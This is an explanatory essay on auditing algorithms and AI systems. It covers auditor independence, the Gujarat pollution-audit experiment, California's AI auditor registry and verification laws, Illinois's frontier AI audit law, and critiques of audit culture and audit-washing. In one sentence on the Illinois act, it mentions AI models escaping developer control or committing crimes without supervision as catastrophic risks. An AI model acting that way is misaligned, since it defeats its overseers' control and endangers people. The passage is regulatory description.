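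An auditor can give an opinion on the company's procedures, which usually change more slowly than its software. In its report on X, BDO describes the subject of its audit as the "systems and processes" the company uses to comply. Such an opinion can still apply after the company updates the algorithm, but it gives readers less information about what the algorithm does.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests attaching conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Automated monitoring would track the parts of a system that change quickly. An opinion on the call-centre program might apply only to a particular version, a threshold of 70 and applicants similar to those in the trial. It would lapse if the company moved the threshold to 75. Software could detect that change at once, but a gradual change in who applies is harder to spot.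 The conditions need to be loose enough for the opinion to survive minor repairs, but strict enough to end it if retraining doubles the error rate for one group.

To set those conditions, an auditor has to know how large a change matters, and there is no accepted materiality threshold for harm to people. Accountants can add up errors in dollars, compare the total with profit and ask whether it would change an investor's decision. The European regulation requires auditors to set a materiality threshold but leaves its level to their own judgement, defining it as the point beyond which errors "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions".

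A single percentage can't serve as the threshold for every duty. If an auditor tolerates failures in 1% of cases, a platform that answers two million complaints a year could send 20,000 late replies, most of which would be a nuisance. Under the same limit, a platform with two million teenage users could recommend self-harm videos to 20,000 of them. The auditor could set a stricter threshold for protecting teenagers, but would then have to decide how many of them a platform may expose before it fails the audit, and neither the act nor the regulation gives a number.

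## Independence: who pays, chooses and oversees the auditor

An auditor who has to decide how many teenagers a platform may expose to harmful videos can be strict or lenient, and the platform will usually prefer leniency. Independence means that the auditor can reach and report a conclusion without having to please the organisation under examination. It depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication and who can punish bad work. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others:

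| | *Gender Shades* | HireVue's audit by ORCAA | Financial audit of a US-listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | Nobody; the researchers picked the companies | HireVue | Independent directors of the company |
| **Who paid** | The researchers' employers | HireVue | The company |
| **Who set the scope** | The researchers | HireVue | The law and auditing standards |
| **Who controlled publication** | The researchers | HireVue | The law, which requires the company to publish the opinion |
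| **Who could punish bad work** | Other researchers, through criticism | HireVue, as the client | Licensing boards, the PCAOB, the SEC and the courts |

Even *Gender Shades* had a financial tie to one of the three companies it tested, because Gebru worked for Microsoft. But the researchers chose the question and described their method in enough detail for others to check, so readers didn't have to rely only on the researchers' good faith.

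### HireVue and ORCAA

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In 2020, it hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to audit its work. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It also announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected in the magazine Fast Company that the announcement made the audit look broader than it was. Raji and colleagues make the same complaint in *Outsider Oversight*. ORCAA had reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and had not independently tested the company's data or models. HireVue controlled the audit's scope, publicised the results through its own channels, and required readers of the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

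None of this shows that ORCAA's findings were wrong. It's reasonable to audit one product at a time, and HireVue had no legal duty to commission an audit or show anyone the result. But a reader who noticed that the announcement went further than the report could have broken the agreement by quoting the report to prove it. If ORCAA had been free to publish the report itself, the audit would have been much harder to misrepresent, even with HireVue paying for it.

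### What other kinds of inspection show

Evidence from other industries suggests that these arrangements affect what auditors report. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that American car owners were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier factory audits, auditors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before.

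The evidence is mixed on whether replacing the auditor regularly solves the problem of familiarity. A new auditor is less likely to be friendly with the managers but also knows less about the business. One study of financial audits found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected past accounts more often in the first two years after a change.

An auditor's independence also depends on who controls the scope of the audit. A researcher who examined factory audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers found that they had missed several major violations, and blamed this partly on managers screening the auditors' information and interviews.

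Most of these studies compare auditors who were already working under different conditions, so other differences between them might explain part of the pattern. For instance, stations that sell repairs may attract different customers than stations that don't. A randomised experiment avoids this problem.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. Gujarat required a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported it to the state's pollution board.

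The study covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system and left the rest under the usual one:

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the auditor** | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| **Who paid** | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed fee |
| **Who checked the work** | Nobody systematically | A separate team, which repeated some of the measurements |
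| **Did accuracy affect pay?** | No | Yes, in the second year |

The repeated measurements, called back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same factories. Auditors knew that back-checks might happen but not which readings the team would repeat.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had reported many of the offending factories as just below the limit.

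Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both systems during the experiment and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Emissions from factories in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest drop compared with the usual variation between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the pollution board once it received accurate reports.

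Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditees shouldn't pay their auditors. That may be right, but the experiment alone can't establish it, because the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how the audits were checked all at the same time. Perhaps back-checks would have produced most of the improvement even if the factories had kept paying.

### Would it work for software?

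Back-checks should suit software well, since repeating a calculation often costs less than sending a team up a chimney to repeat a measurement. Suppose an auditor examines 50 hiring programs in a year and reports falsely on five of them. If a regulator picks ten of the 50 at random and repeats the work, it has about a 69% chance of catching at least one false report. This only works if the auditor keeps the records and the vendor keeps the version of the program that the auditor tested.

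The other conditions are harder to reproduce. Gujarat had numerical limits on pollution, so two teams could disagree about a reading but not about what counted as a violation. Auditors of hiring programs have no such agreed limit, so two honest auditors can reach different conclusions.

Random assignment also requires a supply of auditors who can do one another's work. That may be feasible for hiring programs, but few people can competently test the most advanced AI models, so a lottery might pick someone who can't. Some of the qualified people have also worked for the companies that build these models.

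Finally, the factories cut their pollution under a regulator that could punish or close them. A more honest auditor in New York would produce a more accurate table of impact ratios, but Local Law 144 sets no limit on those ratios.

### The proposals in *Outsider Oversight*

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and food safety, and concluded that requiring an audit is not enough. If the auditee chooses the auditor, sets the scope and faces no consequences afterwards, they argue, the result may be hard to distinguish from an internal audit. Their main proposals are:

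- **Selection and payment.** A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.
- **Access.** Vetted auditors would have a right to the data and systems they need, with some protection from lawsuits.
- **Oversight.** A board modelled on the PCAOB would set standards, restrict the sale of other services and discipline auditors.
- **Publication.** Auditors would file every report in a register, from which the public or vetted readers could obtain at least a summary.
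- **Complaints.** A national system would collect reports of harm, to help auditors decide where to look.

They want campaign groups, law firms and journalists to qualify as auditors, as well as academics, who may prefer questions that lead to a publication. They favour accreditation by a professional body over government licences. Licences tend to reduce the number of people who can offer a service, and studies of accountants, dentists and teachers give mixed evidence that stricter licensing improves quality. There is better evidence that training helps. One study found that food-safety inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

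Companies object that giving auditors access would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues answer that every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information, and that an auditor can often test a product without receiving a copy. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests companies' face recognition software through a special interface. The public needn't see everything the auditor sees. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes only a summary of the evidence on a medical device's safety and effectiveness, after removing confidential material.

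Privacy is a stronger objection, because the information belongs to people who haven't agreed to the audit. Companies have sometimes used it to obstruct researchers, as Facebook did with the New York University team, but researchers can also misuse data. One academic collected data through a Facebook app and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. Under the proposals, an auditor who misused data could lose their accreditation. That might deter others but wouldn't recover the data, so for many questions it would be safer to give auditors remote access that releases only totals.

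The third objection is cost. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If an algorithm audit cost as much, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend less than half a percent of it, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 44%. An audit costs less if it has a precise question to answer. For example, checking whether an advertising system breaks a particular housing law is a much smaller job than checking whether it is ethical.

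### California's registry of auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029, to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering.

A covered AI audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". An AI auditor is someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. If the call-centre company hired a firm to check how it prepares the risk assessments that California's privacy rules require, the firm would probably have to register. An academic who sent the company matched applications for her own research probably wouldn't, because she would be testing outputs and not acting for a third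 party. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required. The final definition can also include audits that a company chooses to have.

To register, an auditor has to list any certifications it holds, describe its services and submit its standard procedure, with trade secrets removed if necessary. It doesn't have to pass an examination. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

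The auditor must not audit its own work or have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. People working on the audit must not negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit, and the audit firm must not assign anyone who had a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this, so auditors can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends if it wasn't discussed earlier.

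Licensed accountants have to register too, but the law treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's. It makes a similar allowance for the contents of their reports. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses them. This spares accountants a second set of rules when they already have a regulator, but it also makes the public depend on the board to judge work that may have required statistical tests of software.

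The agency may investigate other auditors after receiving a report of misconduct, and can remove them from the registry or refer their cases to the attorney general. Auditors first get a chance to contest the finding or correct the problem. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections.

The law also doesn't require anyone to publish the audit. The auditor gives its report to the auditee, which has little reason to complain about a lenient one. The auditor's own employees are therefore the people most likely to know about bad work, and the law forbids the auditor from silencing them or retaliating if they report it.

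### Independent verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher status for auditors. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI and choosing how to measure them. It must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each year it must tell the agency and the legislature about changes in its relevant sources of funding.

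No company has to hire one of these organisations. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have given companies a strong reason to do so. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified AI model, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the enacted version, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

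Under the presumption, a developer that chose and paid its certifier could have bought partial protection from lawsuits, and a strict certifier would have had trouble finding clients. Dropping the presumption removed that serious danger, but it also gives companies less reason to use the system at all.

### The arguments over California's laws

Supporters compare the laws with financial regulation. Citizen Portal reports that the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405 that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements". Newsom cited recent incidents involving AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

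The Business Software Alliance (BSA) opposed both, again because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In its 2025 letter, BSA had also warned that there were too few resources for AI audits. One BSA member, EY, sells such audits, so interests within the industry differ.

The California Chamber of Commerce told the hearing that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of inconsistent quality and create distrust. The final law only partly addresses this concern, because it requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where there are none, a careless firm could advertise its registration number, and many customers would probably take it as a sign of quality despite the state's disclaimer.

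A registry at least lets customers find out who sells audits and which procedures those auditors say they follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the laws lay the groundwork for future audit requirements.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois had already gone further. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Dougherty (2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold meant to capture the most advanced models.

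The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident might involve a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, commits a serious crime without human supervision or escapes its developer's control. The law doesn't require an audit for discrimination, so it wouldn't help the call centre's applicants.

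From January 1, 2028, the company must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor needs staff or contractors with technical expertise in the safety of such models.

The act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These conditions protect dangerous information, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

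The company has to publish the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and the act doesn't guarantee them a complete one, so the company has some control over what its regulators read.

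The company also has considerable control over the audit's scope. The act lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, but lets the company set the thresholds. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

Supporters argued that government should treat AI as it had treated cars and air travel. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, told the Daily Herald that government had built safeguards so that people could trust those technologies, rather than banning them or leaving them alone. Pritzker said that states had to act because the federal government was unwilling to. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They could easily afford an audit, and the law lets them choose the auditor.

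Much of the technology industry opposed the Illinois audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence. One practical concern, described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that companies will have to follow different rules in each state. The Illinois act partly addresses this by letting developers comply through a federal law instead, if the state finds the federal law's audit and reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own.

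A developer that violates the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit provisions set qualifications for auditors but create no body to license them, inspect their work or discipline them.

### Paid by the auditee, but answerable to others

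The auditee usually pays for financial audits too, so payment alone is not a fair reason to reject an algorithm audit. But regulators can catch and punish a financial auditor who gives an unjustified opinion to please the client. A state board can take away an accountant's licence. PCAOB inspectors can pick an audit and look for the evidence behind the opinion. The SEC can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. In 2022 it fined EY $100 million because employees had cheated on exams, including ethics exams, and the firm had misled investigators about the cheating.

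Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly issued shares can also sue an accountant who certified misleading accounts, and the accountant has to show that it investigated reasonably. A job applicant rejected by a badly audited program has no comparable statute to use against the auditor.

Supervision means that financial auditors must expect someone other than the client to read their working papers, although it didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. California will require registered AI auditors to keep their working papers for ten years, but it assigns nobody to read them unless someone complains.

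## Audit culture: the argument that audits produce comfort rather than control

Michael Power, a financial auditor who became a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, thought that much auditing did little more than reassure people that somebody had checked. An auditor's working papers can provide this reassurance even if nobody reads them. *The Audit Society* (1997) examines how auditing spread beyond company accounts. Medical audits, teaching audits, environmental audits and "value for money" audits of public spending had all appeared in Britain and North America since the early 1980s.

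### Why checking spread

Power gave three causes, according to *In checking, we trust* (1997), the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor's review of the book in Times Higher Education. Governments needed to hold down spending, and free-market politicians wanted a smaller public sector. The third cause, and perhaps the most important, was the New Public Management, a movement to run public services more like businesses. Its supporters claimed to speak for taxpayers and distrusted professions that supervised themselves. A government that no longer wanted to run hospitals and universities directly could have them audited instead.

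According to *La société de l'audit*, Compernolle's summary of Power's book, Power refused to define "audit" precisely and argued that the word's vagueness let people apply it almost anywhere.

Power also saw a loss of trust, and compared excessive checking to four people loading trucks who worry so much about each other slacking that they hire a fifth to watch. But he didn't believe in a golden age before audits. In a newspaper article from the mid-1990s, he accepted that there were bad teachers, badly run businesses and real waste. He complained that nobody had costed all the checking or examined whether services got better.

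In *Audit Cultures* (2000), Marilyn Strathern collected studies of the same trend by fellow social anthropologists. The book treats the new forms of accountability as both a help and a hindrance to good work. Academics found auditing hard to oppose in principle because it stood for things they valued, such as responsibility and openness. Fondazione Bassetti's (2005) review of the book describes Eleanor Rimoldi's chapter on New Zealand, where quality checks reached courses from critical theory to beauty therapy. Skills that students had learned as a whole became separate "units of learning".

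Another chapter helps to explain Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*. Richard Harper studied officials of the International Monetary Fund on a mission to assess a country's economy. Besides collecting figures, they had to build up an agreed picture with the local authorities, partly through formal meetings that gave the figures their standing. In a ritual of verification, people are convinced in large part because the accepted procedure was followed, and they would be convinced whether or not the result was correct.

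### From records to comfort

Power's case rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. An auditor can check an activity only if it leaves records.
2. Organisations therefore change how they work in order to produce such records.
3. Auditors then check the records, and the systems that produce them, more than the activity itself.
4. So an organisation can get a clean audit while the activity goes badly, and the audit comforts people without giving anyone control.

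When Britain tried to audit its own auditors, a new monitoring unit inspected accountancy firms, and firms of all sizes had to invest in documents showing how they reached their judgements. Many small firms had little on paper, so the unit marked them down for lack of evidence. It couldn't distinguish a bad audit from a good one that nobody had written up, and it eventually stopped inspecting small firms. Compernolle reports that the unit could confirm that the other firms had followed the profession's procedures, but that this revealed little about whether their audits were any good.

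Cost also pushes auditors towards checking systems, as financial auditors do with internal controls. Under BS 5750, a British quality standard, a manufacturer set its own objectives and an outsider checked that it had a system for meeting them, so a firm with modest objectives could pass.

Power thought that failures rarely discredit auditing because nobody can measure how much certainty an audit produces. When a company collapses after a clean opinion, people blame that particular audit and call for more rules and checking. The creation of the PCAOB after Enron fits this pattern, but it also fits the simpler explanation that auditors had needed supervision all along.

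The conclusion that audits produce comfort rather than control follows only if records can look good while the work goes badly. How often that happens is an empirical question, and Power relied mostly on examples. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) acknowledges criticisms that his earlier book concentrated on Britain, chose its cases selectively, and didn't explain what keeps the process going.

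The Gujarat pollution experiment provides better evidence, but it supports only part of his case. Under the usual system, auditors passed most of the factories that broke the limit, a clear case of comfort without control. But the reformed system produced more honest reports and less pollution, which shows that audits can produce control under the right conditions.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, tries to supply the missing explanation. He argues that staff who produce the same records year after year come to treat them as the facts about their work, even if they know the figures leave a lot out. They then start keeping records nobody required. This could explain why auditing keeps growing despite decades of complaints. Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, call it "the water in which we swim"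 and think people barely see it as something they could challenge.

### Keeping the audit away from the work, or letting it take over

Power described decoupling as one of two ways an audit can fail. In decoupling, an organisation keeps the audit separate from its real work. When assessors began to examine teaching at British universities, the universities set up special units to deal with them. These units cost money and shielded the teaching from much of the scrutiny.

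Colonisation means that people do their work to suit the audit. The Research Assessment Exercise rated British universities' research, and the ratings came to influence their funding. This gave academics a reason to teach less and publish more, and to write articles for prestigious journals rather than books. Power wrote that activities without a performance measure, such as organising conferences or reviewing other people's work, "ceased to have official value".

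Neither outcome is ever complete, and both can occur in the same profession. British doctors responded to the reforms by promoting local, voluntary audits that they ran themselves, which limited outside inspection, but managers' aims still influenced medicine.

Colonisation isn't always a failure, though. Value-for-money audits were meant to change how public services worked. If an audit measures the right thing, the organisation ought to change to meet it.

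### Do the premises hold for algorithms?

Software leaves more records than a lecture or a consultation. The call-centre program can log every application, score and recommendation, so a lack of records limits its auditor less than it limited the assessors of British universities. The people who work with the program are harder to audit. A log may show that an applicant scored 64, but not whether a recruiter read her form anyway. An auditor also can't compare groups if nobody recorded who belonged to them, a problem that also limited the 2026 pymetrics study.

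The IBM Center for The Business of Government uses Power's idea of verifiability, that qualified people who independently examine the same evidence should reach much the same conclusion. For machine learning, this might require a company to document everything from how it cleaned its data to how it trained staff to interpret the results.

Companies do change how they work to produce such evidence, sometimes for the better. A vendor that starts a change log because an auditor will ask for it may also find its own mistakes sooner. But an audit can easily be decoupled from what happens to applicants. Suppose the call-centre company officially lowers its threshold from 70 to 60, so it can publish an impact ratio of 0.83 instead of 0.6. The recruiters still see the scores and, out of habit, call only people with 70 or more, so nothing changes for applicants. Nobody has falsified anything, and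 the auditor has calculated the published figure correctly.

The audit could instead colonise the vendor's work. New York's law covers sex, race and ethnicity, so a vendor with a small testing team might concentrate on those and drop its checks for age and disability. Those checks would lose their official value, much as organising conferences did.

Whether auditors check records more than activity depends on the kind of audit. The European platform audits come closest to Power's description, because their auditors analyse records for every duty but often don't have to test the algorithm. A New York bias auditor calculates rates from the tool's actual results for applicants, which is closer to checking the activity, though it doesn't cover what recruiters do with those results.

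Auditors also have good reason to look at records because, as the IBM Center points out, a badly controlled system can produce good results by chance. Its example is a developer who notices that a loan model favours some groups and adjusts the model until the results even out, without investigating what was wrong with the data. The bias may return when the lender takes on a different population, and an auditor who checked only the outputs would have missed the problem.

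A reader who learns that a program "passed" an audit may take comfort in this because they assume the auditor checked much more than they did. Investors make the same mistake about financial audits, and accountants call this the expectation gap.

### Audit-washing

Power's argument applies to audits done in good faith. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in a paper for the German Marshall Fund, describe a cruder problem that they call "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. An inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms, and the company "can claim credit without doing the work". They think a bad audit is meaningless at best, and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce, because people who might have objected assume that someone has dealt with it.

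Privacy assessments are one example. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a case against a company, it often requires regular outside assessments of the company's privacy programme. Assessors measure the company against its own goals rather than an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it in several cases during the same period, including some suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessment may still have been accurate, since a company can meet its own goals and break the law.

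Facebook's civil rights audit fits the charge less well, because although it evidently fell short of control, it gave the company little comfort either. The auditors' report was scathing, and Laura Murphy, who led the work, later wrote that it had produced "groundbreaking tangible outcomes". Goodman and Trehu object mainly that nothing obliged Facebook to act. They also quote the journalist Casey Newton, who thought the hardest decisions would still fall to one man even if Facebook adopted every proposal. The audit covered only the United States, while critics were examining Facebook's record in other countries too.

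Goodman and Trehu want more auditing, and they want it done properly. They think every audit regime has to settle who conducts the audit, what it covers, why it is done and which standards apply. Clear answers would have exposed the weakness of the Google assessment at once. These answers would do less to address Power's worry, since a company that knows the standard in detail also knows which records to produce.

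### A fair score for the wrong purpose

An audit can meet clear standards without examining the most important choice. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) discusses the US hospital software that was "competently predicting the wrong thing", because it predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients.

They call the general danger "bias laundering". Someone makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors measure how well the system meets it. The choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit, even if nobody intended this.

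Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag possible fraud, and it wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in every group. A bias auditor who compared those rates would find no gap. The office saves money on investigators, while the people it flags spend weeks without benefits as they look for old payslips. Ragnedda and Ruiu would count those burdens as part of the system's performance. They would also have the auditor record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and what would happen without the software. Someone should also check whether the office could leave its vendor without losing essential data, and whether a claimant can reach an official with the power to correct a mistake.

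They argue that none of this would need a new regulator, because existing frameworks contain much of what is needed. For instance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework already includes a decision on whether to go ahead with a system at all.

The proposal would have helped with the hospital software, because anyone required to defend cost as a measure of illness would have struggled to do it. But Power's argument applies to the proposal more than Ragnedda and Ruiu allow. A welfare office can write three pages on the alternatives it considered after it has already decided, and an auditor can confirm that the pages exist without learning whether those alternatives affected the decision.

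There is also a case against letting auditors judge a system's purpose. Financial auditors don't decide whether a company's business is worth having, and a contractor hired to audit a welfare system has no mandate to decide how strict the policy should be. The auditor can usefully make that choice public, but to get it changed, the people affected need a say before the office starts using the system. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose giving them one, which goes beyond auditing.

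### How far the replies go

Much of Power's argument doesn't apply to outside testers. Someone who submits matched applications uses the company's responses as evidence and doesn't depend on its records. The premise that auditors check records more than activity therefore doesn't hold for these testers, and the company's record-keeping matters less. A tester who counted interview invitations would not be misled by the lowered threshold at the call centre.

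Companies can still change to suit an outsider's test, as the companies retested in *Actionable Auditing* may have done. Testers can also choose unrealistic inputs. Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people better evidence of what an online feed does than data from simulated users.

Mökander accepts Power's view that the main function of a financial audit is to produce comfort, but replies that open and regular procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. For example, a union that distrusts an employer's hiring software may accept a yearly audit whose rules both sides know. Mökander disputes only the low value that Power put on comfort and leaves the argument's three premises unchallenged.

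The comfort an audit gives is worth having only if the audit can also produce bad news. Power thought that openly negative reports were very rare because they would damage confidence in the institutions involved. The European platform audits are an exception, since most have ended in a negative overall opinion. Mökander himself warns, however, that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, and that the resulting false sense of security can make accidents more likely.

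Power's conclusion that audits produce comfort rather than control is much weaker if regulators, courts or campaigners act on what an audit finds, as Diakopoulos thinks they must, because the control then comes from them. A rejected applicant's lawyer can show a judge a published impact ratio, but she can't use a report whose readers had to promise not to disclose it, as readers of HireVue's report did.

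Power's 2019 article gives this reply some support. He no longer treats auditing as inherently harmful, because keeping records can make a value visible and practical. Health economists could discuss the cost of a patient's care in theory, but hospitals couldn't manage it until accountants measured it. Similarly, an employer that has to calculate impact ratios may discover for the first time how often its software recommends Black women.

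But the premises about records still hold, because people who act on misleading information will make bad decisions. FTI had cleared X on researchers' access to data, one of the duties the European Commission later fined the company for breaching. If the Commission had relied on the audit instead of investigating for itself, it would have had no reason to act on that duty.

The objection about purpose is the hardest to meet. The researchers who exposed the hospital software met it from outside, with their own question and a hospital's medical records. They also had an advantage few auditors will have, because hardly anyone disputed that the extra help should go to the sickest patients. But people disagree about how many honest claimants a welfare office may inconvenience to catch one fraud, and testing the office's software cannot settle that.
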